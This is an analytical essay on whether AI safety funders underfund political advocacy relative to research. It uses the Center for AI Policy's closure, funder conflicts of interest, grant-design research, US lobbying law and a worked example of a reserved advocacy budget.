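Green-Lowe noticed that these funders employed about four researchers for every advocate, and that the field they funded had a similar ratio, between three and four to one. He inferred that grantmakers fund researchers because they are researchers themselves. He argued that people tend to like those who share their professional background and find their arguments easier to follow.

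The match between the team's backgrounds and its grants is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because bias would not normally produce it. If a team with a research majority voted on every grant and each member favored applicants with their own background, nearly all the money would go to research. Bias would produce a ratio close to the team's own only if each grantmaker controlled an equal share of the money and spent it on people like themselves.

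Ordinary recruitment explains the match more simply. Funders hiring 24 people at random from a field with 3.6 governance researchers per advocate would have hired 18.8 researchers and 5.2 advocates on average. Green-Lowe found the equivalent of 19 and 5. So the field's makeup could have determined the funders' makeup, rather than the reverse. A funder might also have decided years ago that research mattered more than advocacy, and so both hired researchers and funded research.

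American tax law has a similar effect. Donors can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to one. If a donor saves 37 cents in tax on each dollar given to a charity, giving a charity $1.59 costs the donor the same as giving a 501(c)(4) $1. The 501(c)(4) must therefore do 59% more good per dollar to be worth the same to that donor.

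Comparing funders would be a better test. Green-Lowe rated SFF above average for political expertise, and SFF has funded several advocacy groups, including his own. LTFF published sample portfolios of twenty grants it might make at different budgets, and none was for direct political advocacy. Both facts fit his theory. But there are only five funders, and SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, has strong views about slowing AI down.

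But one LTFF manager told Green-Lowe that political advocacy as a whole seemed unpromising. The manager had worked at Green-Lowe's own advocacy organisation until February 2024, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain his doubts.

### The Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe wrote the census after most of these funders had refused to support the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which he ran. Four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023. By January 2025 it had ten staff, including three who had each worked on or around Capitol Hill for at least a decade.

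CAIP's main product was a model bill, which it published in April 2024 and revised a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The bill would have made developers of the most advanced systems pay for independent audits, and let a small government office block a release when an audit was inadequate. CAIP wanted the government to be able to impose a pause, though it did not ask for one. Green-Lowe reported that by May 2025 the group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three offices to strengthen the safety provisions of their own bills. None of those bills passed, but Congress passed very little that session. CAIP was also the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on helping DNA suppliers check who their customers are.

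The results of all this are hard to judge. Green-Lowe would not name the three offices because that would breach Washington etiquette, so a donor could not easily check his best evidence. A former member of his policy team later wrote that nobody really knew how much CAIP had accomplished, because it was building relationships for a crisis that had not yet come.

In 2024, donors wrote six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. The following year, Green-Lowe asked Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF, Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang for money, and all eight turned him down. CAIP needed $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left. It stopped operating within weeks of his public appeal.

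A bias toward research does not explain why CAIP's funding fell by more than half between the two years, since grantmakers had much the same backgrounds in both. It also does not explain every refusal, because MIRI had itself given up most of its research for policy and communications, and it wanted a far stronger law than CAIP did.

### What the funders gave as reasons

Open Philanthropy's letter was the most detailed. Its staff liked CAIP's policy ideas and acknowledged its progress with lawmakers, but doubted its political skill and considered its lobbying record too weak to meet the "especially high bar" they set for 501(c)(4) groups. They also said that several other organisations were doing great advocacy and that there were not enough donors for all of them. Longview's staff said that CAIP was doing good work, but that they knew of more promising opportunities in AI policy than their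 donors could fund.

If those accounts are accurate, the money CAIP wanted may have gone to other policy groups, possibly including other advocates. Green-Lowe assumed it went to research. To find out, we would need to know which applications each funder approved with its last few million dollars that season, and the funders have not published that.

The letter can also support Green-Lowe's argument. Open Philanthropy praised the part of CAIP's work that most resembled research and marked CAIP down for its political work, a field in which few Open Philanthropy staff had experience. They may have judged correctly, since even an amateur can sometimes recognise poor lobbying. But they gave no scores or examples, so Green-Lowe could not tell what a better record would have looked like. One LTFF manager told him that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria. Green-Lowe knew this was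 wrong because he had spent five years scoring applications for homelessness grants against published criteria.

Another major donor tried to multiply the good a group's bills would do by how close they came to passing. Green-Lowe replied that CAIP's bill was less likely to pass than other groups' bills but would do much more good. That answer is fair in principle, but in practice nobody can tell a 0.5% chance of passing from a 2% chance, and the difference changes the result fourfold. A grantmaker's general feelings about politics can therefore easily sway the estimate.

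The former staff member came to put more weight on CAIP's own mistakes. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. One of them, a co-founder well known in AI safety, went back to research and writing in spring 2024. Some readers suspected that donors had trusted him more than they trusted the organisation. Green-Lowe agreed, though he had no confirmation from the donors. The former staff member still thought that funders set the bar for advocacy too high. He was 90% confident that between 1% and 15% of AI safety money went to direct advocacy, and someone familiar with the field's funding gave him a best guess of 2.5%.

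Someone thinking of rescuing CAIP also had to decide how much the refusals should count. One commenter warned that a group every major funder has rejected is probably worse than it appears, because funders know things they don't say in public. If, for example, each funder would refuse a good group 60% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, eight independent refusals would reduce the chance that the group is good from 50% to under 4%. If all eight funders got their opinions from the same two people in Washington, the refusals would count as only two, and the chance would be 31%. Green-Lowe had heard that some donors relied on third parties, and an adviser to SFF wrote that he was mainly deferring to people in Washington. Donors who treat every refusal as a separate judgement may therefore abandon a good group because of a few opinions that nobody has examined.

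### Open Philanthropy's admission and what changed

Green-Lowe sent drafts of his criticisms to all five funders. Several corrected factual errors, but none explained to his satisfaction why so few of their staff had worked in politics. One grant manager told him that public complaints like his made it harder to recruit such people.

He also quoted a 2016 post in which Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, warned that its decision-makers could become "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views". Karnofsky wrote this while arguing that the risk was worth taking. He thought a few enormous successes would account for most of the good a foundation did, and that the people who recognised such chances early would often be friends who saw the world the same way. A foundation that excluded their advice might miss its best grants.

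Karnofsky listed five precautions. Staff would tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, look for the best counterarguments, try to understand the main issues themselves, ask how friendships might be distorting their views, and consult colleagues without such ties. These precautions deal mainly with friendship, so a grantmaker could follow all five and still consult only colleagues with the same training.

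However, Karnofsky's post did not argue only for research. One of its three examples of great philanthropy was the funding of the conservative legal movement in the United States, a long campaign to change how lawyers and judges think. He also said the foundation should not avoid controversy and should not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. That last principle helps explain the letter CAIP received, and it also makes bias harder for outsiders to detect.

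Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, answered other critics after the 2024 election. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he said that millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available for policy groups on the political right, but years of searching had turned up only a few projects good enough to recommend. CAIP's rejection letter describes the opposite problem, with too many good advocacy groups for the available donors. Both could be true, since CAIP was not a right-wing group and 501(c)(4) money is unusually scarce. But a would-be founder who had heard only one of these accounts would misunderstand what funders lacked.

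In another post, lukeprog wrote that a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He also thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. A grantmaker with those beliefs would prefer quiet policy work to public campaigns regardless of his training.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its staff acknowledged that philanthropy lacks the feedback a company gets when it is failing. For goals such as reducing the risk of a catastrophe, they said, they rely more on qualitative comparisons and rankings than on formal estimates for each grant, so they have kept the kind of judgement that Green-Lowe objected to.

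The staff have begun to change. In April 2025, shortly after making its final decision on CAIP, Open Philanthropy hired someone whom Green-Lowe considered a genuine political expert. Since then Coefficient Giving has recruited a new head of American AI policy with extensive experience of national policymaking, who is hiring "grantmakers, operators, and policy entrepreneurs". Muehlhauser's team now concentrates on international policy. Making policy is not quite the same as campaigning for it, but the new staff's experience is much closer to what Green-Lowe wanted. The change also makes it possible to test whether the grantmakers' backgrounds were holding advocacy back. If they were, advocacy's share of American policy grants should rise more under the new team than at funders whose staff have stayed the same.

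### Donors whose money comes from AI companies

A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested a different explanation. The reader wrote that most big funders had invested in AI companies or had close ties to people who had, so a group that was good at slowing AI down would struggle to raise money from them. The reader was not confident that this had affected CAIP, and pointed out that Tallinn had funded CAIP despite investing early in Anthropic. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, and the foundation he finances turned CAIP down. These different outcomes suggest that a stake in Anthropic does not by itself determine whether a donor's money goes to a group like CAIP.

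Personal ties between funders and grantees are easier to document than their effect on grants. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky lived with OpenAI employee Dario Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic. Daniela is its president, and Karnofsky, now her husband, has joined the company, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funds. Staff may still disclose them internally, but outsiders can no longer compare grants that involve such relationships with those that don't.

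In the best-documented case of a donor's wishes limiting AI grants, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy said that the limits were fuzzy and that his team recommended such projects to other donors instead. A critic answered that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so its preferences would affect which projects people bothered to propose. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, particularly for his own team.

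Nobody has published comparable evidence that a donor blocked a grant to protect an AI investment. Muehlhauser's team collected examples of its staff and grantees publicly criticising AI companies, though some of the people listed turned out not to be grantees. Another Open Philanthropy manager said a training programme's links to protests against AI companies played no part in the decision not to fund it. These replies are some evidence against crude pressure, but they can't rule out a milder effect, in which people who trust AI companies are more likely to be hired as grantmakers and then sincerely judge campaigns against those companies to be premature.

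The sums at stake are growing. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company's share structure lets them do this without losing voting control. The company went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the offering was the largest on record and that the first day's closing price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. An Anthropic employee has pointed out that the pledges are not legally binding, and he expects the money to come with a significant bias in the company's favour. Coefficient, which Semafor calls a favourite of Anthropic's executives, is likely to distribute much of it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how the people who run the company and those who built the foundation have had close ties.

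Coefficient Giving has been trying to depend less on a single couple. It directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in the first ten and a half months of 2025. But if most of its new donors made their fortunes at Anthropic, it will depend on one company instead.

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. This creates a conflict of interest even for donors who want nothing for themselves. Ransohoff attributes $370 billion to the OpenAI Foundation and to Anthropic's founders and staff. If a strict law reduced that sum by 1%, future giving would fall by up to $3.7 billion, enough to run CAIP for over 2,000 years. A donor could oppose the law because of what else that money could fund, and feel unselfish in doing so. How often donors reason this way is unknown, but a grantmaker who wants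 to fund a campaign for such a law should expect to hear the argument.

### How far experts agree

Good proposals are hard to recognise, so grantmakers can disagree for reasons other than background or money. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of AI safety proposals to test how well AI models could pick the one that experts preferred. The paper estimates that humans would match the experts' choice 77% of the time. The best model matched it 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang described in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), so funders can't yet get a reliable second opinion from AI.

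If two experts also agree with each other 77% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, each picks the better proposal about 87% of the time. A majority of five such experts would be right about 98% of the time. So a funder can remove most random error by asking more people.

Asking more people does not help when they all make the same mistake. If five grantmakers learned from the same teachers that lobbying is futile, the fifth opinion adds almost nothing to the first. *TASTE* can't detect a shared error because it treats the experts' choices as correct. Judges would probably also agree less when comparing a research proposal with a lobbying campaign, since the two are quite different ways of reducing the risk.

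### An audit with two panels

A funder could look for a shared error by giving the same proposals to two panels, one of people trained in research and the other of people trained in advocacy. Neither panel would see the other's scores. The figures below are invented averages on a ten-point scale.

| Panel | Research proposals | Advocacy proposals | Preference for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-trained | 7.0 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
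| Advocacy-trained | 6.2 | 6.4 | −0.2 |

The research-trained panel may have preferred the research proposals by 1.5 points because they were better, not because the panel was biased. But both panels read the same proposals, so the quality of the proposals can't explain why their preferences differ by 1.7 points. If there are equal numbers of each kind of proposal, the panels' overall averages are 6.25 and 6.3, so the difference isn't due to one panel being harsher either. The remaining explanations are background, other differences between the two groups, and chance.

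Whether a gap between the two panels could be due to chance depends mostly on the number of judges. If people within each panel vary in how much they favour research, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the averages of two panels of five has a standard error of 0.95, so a gap of 1.7 could easily be luck. With twelve judges on each panel, the standard error is 0.61, and a gap that size is unlikely to be luck. Having the judges read more proposals would not solve the problem, because the same few people would bring the same quirks to each one. Green-Lowe found only one full advocacy expert across all five funders, so the funders would have to recruit most of the second panel from outside.

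Small differences in scores can have large effects on grants. Suppose that a funder receives equal numbers of research and advocacy proposals, and that the scores for each kind have a standard deviation of one point. If the funder pays for everything that scores at least 6, the research-trained panel approves 84% of the research proposals and 31% of the advocacy proposals, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. If tight money raises the threshold to 7, the panel approves 50% and 7%, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. At that higher threshold, the advocacy-trained panel would approve 21% of the research proposals and 27% of the advocacy proposals. A modest preference therefore skews grants most when a funder is most selective. LTFF, which scores applications from −5 to +5, once raised its threshold from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9. Open Philanthropy said that its threshold for groups like CAIP was especially high.

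If the gap of 1.7 points is not luck, the judges' backgrounds affect their scores, but the gap doesn't show which panel is right. The research-trained judges may underrate work they have never done, while the advocacy-trained judges may overrate their own profession, and some might hope that more money for advocacy would mean more jobs for their friends. Averaging the two sets of scores gives 6.6 for research and 5.95 for advocacy, but the correct scores may not be halfway between the two panels' scores.

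To learn more, the funder would need predictions that can be proved wrong. It could ask both panels how many of ten lobbying grantees will get an amendment into a bill within a year. If the research-trained panel says two, the advocacy-trained panel says five, and four grantees do, the research-trained panel was too pessimistic about what lobbyists can do. The panels could still disagree about how much an amendment reduces the danger from AI.

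## Choosing a correction and checking that it worked

A funder that suspects its portfolio leans too far toward research can try several corrections, but most address only one cause of the imbalance. For example, hiring former lobbyists to review proposals won't help if no lobbyists apply, and training campaigners won't help if reviewers turn them down.

| Suspected cause | Correction | Sign that the diagnosis is wrong |
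|---|---|---|
| Grantmakers favour work like their own | Mixed review panels, and staff who have worked in politics | Reviewers from both backgrounds rank the proposals alike |
| Only projects with visible output survive | Longer grants, and renewal rules that tolerate failure | Newcomers and veterans work on the same mix of problems |
| The career ladder leads only to research | Paid programmes and first jobs outside research | Advocacy posts already attract plenty of good candidates |
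| Unknown | A reserved budget or separate fund, with an end date | The ordinary process would have funded the same grants |

### Reviewers who have done the work

A funder whose reviewers all come from research can bring in people who have lobbied, campaigned or worked in a political office. Paying them by the day lets the funder start within weeks. A two-panel audit beforehand would show whether the change is likely to matter. All reviewers should score alone before any discussion, so that the most confident speaker doesn't decide the result.

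The economist Danielle Li studied review panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, and reported in 2017 that reviewers judged proposals in their own area more accurately than others did, but were also biased in its favour. Their expertise slightly outweighed their bias. Former lobbyists may likewise be good at spotting a weak lobbying plan but too generous to lobbying in general. That is a reason to mix them with researchers rather than replace both groups with neutral generalists.

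Reviewers can judge only the proposals that arrive, so a funder also needs staff who know which campaigners are about to leave their jobs and might start something. Green-Lowe wants the large AI safety funders to keep advertising jobs until they have hired at least ten experienced advocates and ten people who have made grants at conventional foundations. At $250,000 each, all twenty would cost $5 million a year, about half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI safety in 2026. Smaller funders could share one of these hires.

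### Written criteria

In the last post of *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe also proposes formal grantmaking procedures, modelled on those he used for homelessness grants in about 30 counties in the western United States. The funder announced its goal, budget, timetable and scoring rules. Independent judges applied the rules, and everyone could see the scores. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Green-Lowe would let an AI safety funder overrule the total score if someone wrote down the reason.

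He estimates that a funder giving $100 million a year could set aside at least $600,000 for this, about 5% of a typical foundation's overheads. For a smaller donor, he suggests hiring an analyst for three months at about $50,000. He thinks this could start to make sense on a budget of $100,000 if a well-chosen advocacy grant does twice as much good as a research grant. At that size the donor would only break even, because the remaining $50,000 spent on advocacy would do as much good as the full $100,000 spent on research.

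One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that formal targets invite gaming. A group that earns points for congressional meetings, for example, might schedule hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that a funder can also score the quality of meetings, and that a restaurant has no easy way to pass a hygiene inspection without cleaning its kitchen. But unlike an inspector looking at a kitchen floor, a funder can rarely see whether a meeting changed a senator's mind. Green-Lowe himself says that AI governance offers very little feedback on which grants succeeded.

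Written criteria can also preserve a bias. Suppose a funder scores past output, influence on decision-makers and clarity of plan. A research proposal gets 9, 3 and 8 out of ten, and an advocacy proposal gets 4, 8 and 6. If the weights are 50%, 20% and 30%, research wins 7.5 to 5.4. If the first two weights are swapped, advocacy wins 6.6 to 5.7. Written weights can still be wrong, but an outsider can see them and object, which nobody could do with the letter Open Philanthropy sent to CAIP.

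Green-Lowe offers no evidence that foundations with scoring rules achieve more than those without, and the counties he describes used such rules because federal law required it. A funder could still easily adopt the most useful parts by publishing its criteria, scoring applicants on each one separately, and writing down what it expects each applicant to achieve. Longview says it includes quantitative predictions when it recommends a grant. Making predictions for some rejected applicants too would help it learn whether it was turning down good advocates.

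### Grants that survive a bad year

If the problem is a filter that keeps only visible results, funders can change how soon grantees have to show them. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 life scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity, with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who relied mainly on NIH grants. The study gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists in earlier funding, high-impact papers and other characteristics.

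HHMI typically appointed scientists for five years and renewed them at least once. Its first review was lenient, and scientists submitted only their five best papers. Scientists could drop a failing project for another, and those not renewed received two more years of funding while they looked for money elsewhere. NIH grants typically lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project, and were hard to renew after a failure.

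The HHMI scientists published an estimated 39% more papers than they would have under NIH terms, 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%, and 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited earlier work. The share of their papers in the top 1% therefore rose by about two-fifths, while the share that did worse than their earlier work hardly changed. Azoulay and colleagues took the larger number of poorly cited papers as a sign of greater risk-taking, but it grew by about as much as total output, so the rise in the share of top papers is better evidence for the programme.

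The HHMI result doesn't prove that patience caused the improvement. HHMI chose people it expected to excel, gave them generous budgets and added to their prestige, which may have brought citations. Statistical matching can't fully correct for those advantages.

Longer grants alone may do little. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at major American research universities how they would respond to a hypothetical grant whose size and length varied at random. Longer grants made only the tenured professors more willing to take risks. Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% moved the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, the professors would have given up about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's terms matter more for who applies than for what the winners do.

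Few independent alignment researchers have tenure, so a promise of money after a failed project may matter more to them than an extra year of initial funding. A funder could offer a three-year grant, review what the researcher has tried and ruled out halfway through, and provide six months' pay at the end if it does not renew the grant.

On a fixed budget, longer grants mean fewer people get a chance. Suppose again that one in ten people working on a hard problem is able, and that an able person has an even chance of a result each year. At $150,000 per person per year, $9 million pays for 60 people for one year or 20 people for three. The funder would identify three able people on average with one-year grants, and 1.75 with three-year grants. Long grants do better if nobody can get a result in the first two years, since one-year grants would then identify no one. They also do better if the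 funder can't find 60 plausible people. Before setting the length of a grant, a funder should therefore ask how long the first real sign of progress usually takes.

### The cost of changing direction

The NIH also reserves money for particular topics by publishing requests for applications, each with its own budget. These run alongside an open competition in which scientists can propose almost anything. Staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they used the requests to fill "portfolio gaps". The director of the NIH's mental health institute said the requests could also support risky work that might score poorly in ordinary review.

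In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used the calls to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change research direction. He measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier papers, then estimated how similarity and money affected the chance of applying. He also accounted for how many competitors a scientist would expect, because larger budgets attract more rivals and ignoring them would make scientists seem less interested in money than they are.

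It took a fourfold increase in expected funding to get a scientist to move by one standard deviation of similarity. An earlier version of the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year. This is a small move. In Myers's example, a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would need about four times the expected funding to work next on a DNA vaccine for the monkey relative of HIV instead of testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys.

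Myers's lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (2024) put the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that 10% more money buys a move about 1% larger. Similarity to a call mattered far more than money. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

An engineer who becomes a lobbyist makes a much bigger change than these virologists, although she has no laboratory to refit. Even if the figure for her were only fourfold, a funder would have to offer $800,000 to move her from a $200,000 research post. That would be enough to hire four people who already lobby. Funders who want more advocacy should therefore look first for people who already do similar work, or for students who have not yet specialised.

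The NIH calls attracted productive scientists, and Myers found that they led to at least as many publications as open grants, so the money was not necessarily wasted. A reserved budget can fund good work, but mostly by researchers whose work was already close to the topic.

A targeted call may also pay for work that would have happened anyway. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) examined 21 targeted calls by a Swedish research foundation between 2011 and 2018. It compared the text of each call with later papers by winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved toward the topic more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no faster than rejected applicants. Writing a proposal may have given applicants new ideas and collaborators, or they may have been moving toward the topic already.

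Mancuso and Broström also say that the NIH winners Myers studied drifted away from the call's topic after a few years, while Myers calls the redirection persistent in his slides. A funder should therefore check what grantees do after the money ends and what rejected applicants do without it. The Swedish result may not apply to advocacy groups. A rejected professor usually keeps her salary and can pursue the idea on a smaller scale, but the advocacy group CAIP closed when it ran out of money.

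Established people are expensive to move, so it should cost less to influence people at the start of their careers. A funder could pay trainees in advocacy as much as research fellows, place them with experienced campaigners and guarantee some of them a first job. Paying fifteen trainees $10,000 a month for six months would cost $900,000. Employing ten of them for a first year at $120,000 each would add $1.2 million. Without those jobs, the programme might only increase the number of people competing for existing ones.

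The Generator Residency is too recent to judge, but an older programme, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973. Its longevity shows that people will leave the laboratory for a paid route into politics. It does not show how many of them would have entered politics without the programme, so a new programme with more good applicants than places should choose some by lottery and track both those selected and those not selected in the lottery.

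### Who decides, and how many must agree

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks several people to judge applications separately. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that twelve recommenders took part in that year's round for Jaan Tallinn, and that the fund expected to distribute $34.92 million. Each recommender estimated how much good further money would do at each organisation. A program then combined the estimates in a way that favours projects one person strongly wants over projects everybody mildly likes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) breaks down the results for 89 organisations and puts AI's share of the money at 86%.

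Averaging reviewers' scores can fund different projects than dividing the money among reviewers. If four reviewers give a campaign 9, 4, 4 and 4, and all give a research project 6, the research project has the higher average, 6 to 5.25. If each reviewer controls a quarter of the money, the one who gave the campaign a 9 can fund it. The Institute for Progress, a policy research group, recommends that government science agencies adopt a similar "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer advance a project when others disagree.

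Regranting takes this further by giving individuals their own budgets to award. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a version called Speculation Grants, which are available to applicants who miss the main deadline. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that $6.15 million of the money recommended that year had already reached grantees this way. A regrantor who knows state politics can support a campaign on a bill before a funder's committee has had time to study the bill.

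Letting one person choose what to fund is dangerous when a project can do harm. If each of twelve people has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful campaign for a good one, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them will want to fund it. A funder could let one person choose a campaign but have someone else with political experience check how it might backfire.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks also show how loosely a funder can reserve money. In 2026 the fund planned to give $10–20 million through its main track, with six recommenders, and smaller amounts through tracks for freedom and fairness. It planned to send every guaranteed eligible main-round application to all three tracks. In 2024 recommendations in the freedom track had totaled $3.29 million, more than the $1–3 million the fund had estimated, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*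 (2024). By 2025, recommenders were crossing between tracks so often that the fund called the distinctions less meaningful. That flexibility may improve individual grants, but it makes a track's budget a poor measure of how much neglected work the fund supports.

Humanity AI instead pools money from ten foundations. Its five-year, $500 million programme covers democracy, education, labour, the arts and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. In May 2026 it announced $8 million in first grants and another $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The two amounts total less than 4% of the pledge.

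The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* says the grantees' work includes policy research, investigative journalism and giving communities a voice in AI standards. Cummings (2026), in *Ten Foundations Just Pooled $18M To Decide Who Builds The Public-Interest Side*, lists twelve recipients, including the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Pulitzer Center. None of the twelve primarily develops AI models. Funders with other backgrounds can evidently build a mostly non-technical portfolio, though these foundations also have different goals from the AI safety funders.

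Pooling money does not guarantee funding for work that promotes restraint. Cummings, who writes for a company that sells grant-writing software, expects a consensus rule to work against a project that excites one foundation's staff but worries the staff of three others. A campaign to halt frontier AI development could easily divide funders this way. Before joining a pool, an AI safety funder should ask whether one member can fund a project alone and whether the pool's aims cover the advocacy the funder considers neglected.

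### What American law allows

Federal tax law defines lobbying more narrowly than most people do. Direct lobbying means giving a legislator or a legislator's staff a view on specific legislation. Grassroots lobbying means giving the public such a view and urging people to act on it, for example by contacting legislators. Explaining to a congressional office how language models work, without taking a position on a bill, is generally not lobbying. Asking an AI company to delay a product or urging a regulator to write a rule generally isn't either. A charity can therefore do much of the work that funders call advocacy without using its lobbying allowance.

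Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code forbids charities to make lobbying a "substantial part" of their activities but does not define "substantial". Most public charities can choose a clearer test under section 501(h) by filing a short form with the Internal Revenue Service. They may then spend on lobbying 20% of their first $500,000 of charitable expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. No more than a quarter of this allowance may go to grassroots lobbying.

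A charity with CAIP's budget of $1.6 million could spend up to $230,000 on lobbying, including up to $57,500 on grassroots work. One with a budget of $16 million could spend up to $950,000, while ten independent charities with budgets of $1.6 million each could spend up to $2.3 million in total. A charity can't raise its limit by splitting itself up, because the law counts affiliated groups together. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if its lobbying spending over several years is far above the limit.

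Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, face stricter rules. A foundation that pays for lobbying normally owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and a further 100% if it doesn't correct the mistake in time. Its managers can owe tax too. Exceptions include nonpartisan analysis and technical advice that a legislative body requests in writing.

A foundation may still give general support to a public charity that lobbies, provided it does not earmark the money for lobbying. It can also fund a specific project, up to the cost of the project's non-lobbying parts. If a charity budgets $500,000 for a project and plans to spend $120,000 of it on lobbying, the foundation may give up to $380,000. General support lets advocates change plans when a bill fails, much as HHMI's scientists could drop a failing experiment.

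| Vehicle | Lobbying | Supporting candidates | Tax deduction for the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Limited | Forbidden | Yes |
| Private foundation | Heavily taxed, with narrow exceptions | Forbidden | Yes |
| Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as its primary activity | No |
| Political action committee | Not its usual purpose | Its main purpose | No |
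| Donor's own money | Unlimited | Allowed within election law | No |

Donors who want more lobbying than a charity is allowed to do often give their own money to a 501(c)(4). Many causes have both a charity and a 501(c)(4), with separate accounts so that deductible money doesn't subsidise the 501(c)(4). Some wealthy donors do part of their giving through an ordinary company, which lacks a foundation's tax advantages but has fewer restrictions.

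Donors use political action committees to spend on elections. A super PAC can raise unlimited sums, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Foreign nationals other than lawful permanent residents may not spend money on American elections, so some of the field's international donors can't give to these committees.

### A $40 million portfolio through one cycle

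Suppose a private foundation gives $40 million a year to AI safety. Very little goes to advocacy or restraint, and its staff can't tell whether the cause is their own taste, a lack of applicants or good judgement. They reserve 10%, or $4 million a year, for those two areas for three years. If a reserved dollar is equally likely to do twice as much good as the dollar it replaces or half as much, the expected gain is worth $1 million a year in ordinary grants. If it does half as much, the foundation loses $2 million worth of good each year.

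In January the foundation writes its eligibility rules. Applicants must spend at least half their budget on persuading identified people to act, or on work that would help someone slow, limit or stop an AI system. At least $2.5 million has to go to persuasion, so that engineering projects can't take up the whole reserve. The foundation's lawyers check that none of its grants earmarks money for lobbying. The founder also offers 501(c)(4) groups $1 million of her own money, which isn't part of the $40 million.

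The open call runs from February to April, and staff advertise it to former congressional aides, unions and consumer groups as well as on the usual AI safety forums. Sixty groups apply. The foundation hires eight outside reviewers, four with research backgrounds and four with advocacy backgrounds. Two reviewers from each background read every application, and each reviewer spends two hours on it. The 480 hours of review cost $72,000 at $150 an hour, less than 2% of the reserve.

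Each reviewer scores the applications alone and predicts what each applicant will achieve in a year. Fourteen applicants meet the minimum standard that the foundation set before the call. They want $6.1 million in total, and the best ten cost exactly $4 million, which is the whole reserve. If only six had met the standard, the foundation would have left the rest of the reserve unspent for the year. The other $36 million goes through the ordinary process.

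In September the foundation compares the weakest grant it funded on each side. Comparing averages would be misleading, because one brilliant lobbying group can raise the average without showing what another $400,000 for lobbying would achieve. The weakest ordinary grant is $400,000 for a new interpretability benchmark, and the weakest reserved grant is $400,000 for briefing state legislators about independent audits. Twelve new judges, six from each background, read both files and say privately which grant they would keep if they could keep only one.

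| Judges who would keep the reserved grant | Next year's reserve |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12, with at least $1 million of good applications unfunded | Raise it to 15% |
| 10 to 12, with less than that unfunded | Hold it at 10% and look for more applicants |
| 3 to 9 | Hold it at 10% |
| 0 to 2 | Cut it to 5%, and end it if this happens again |

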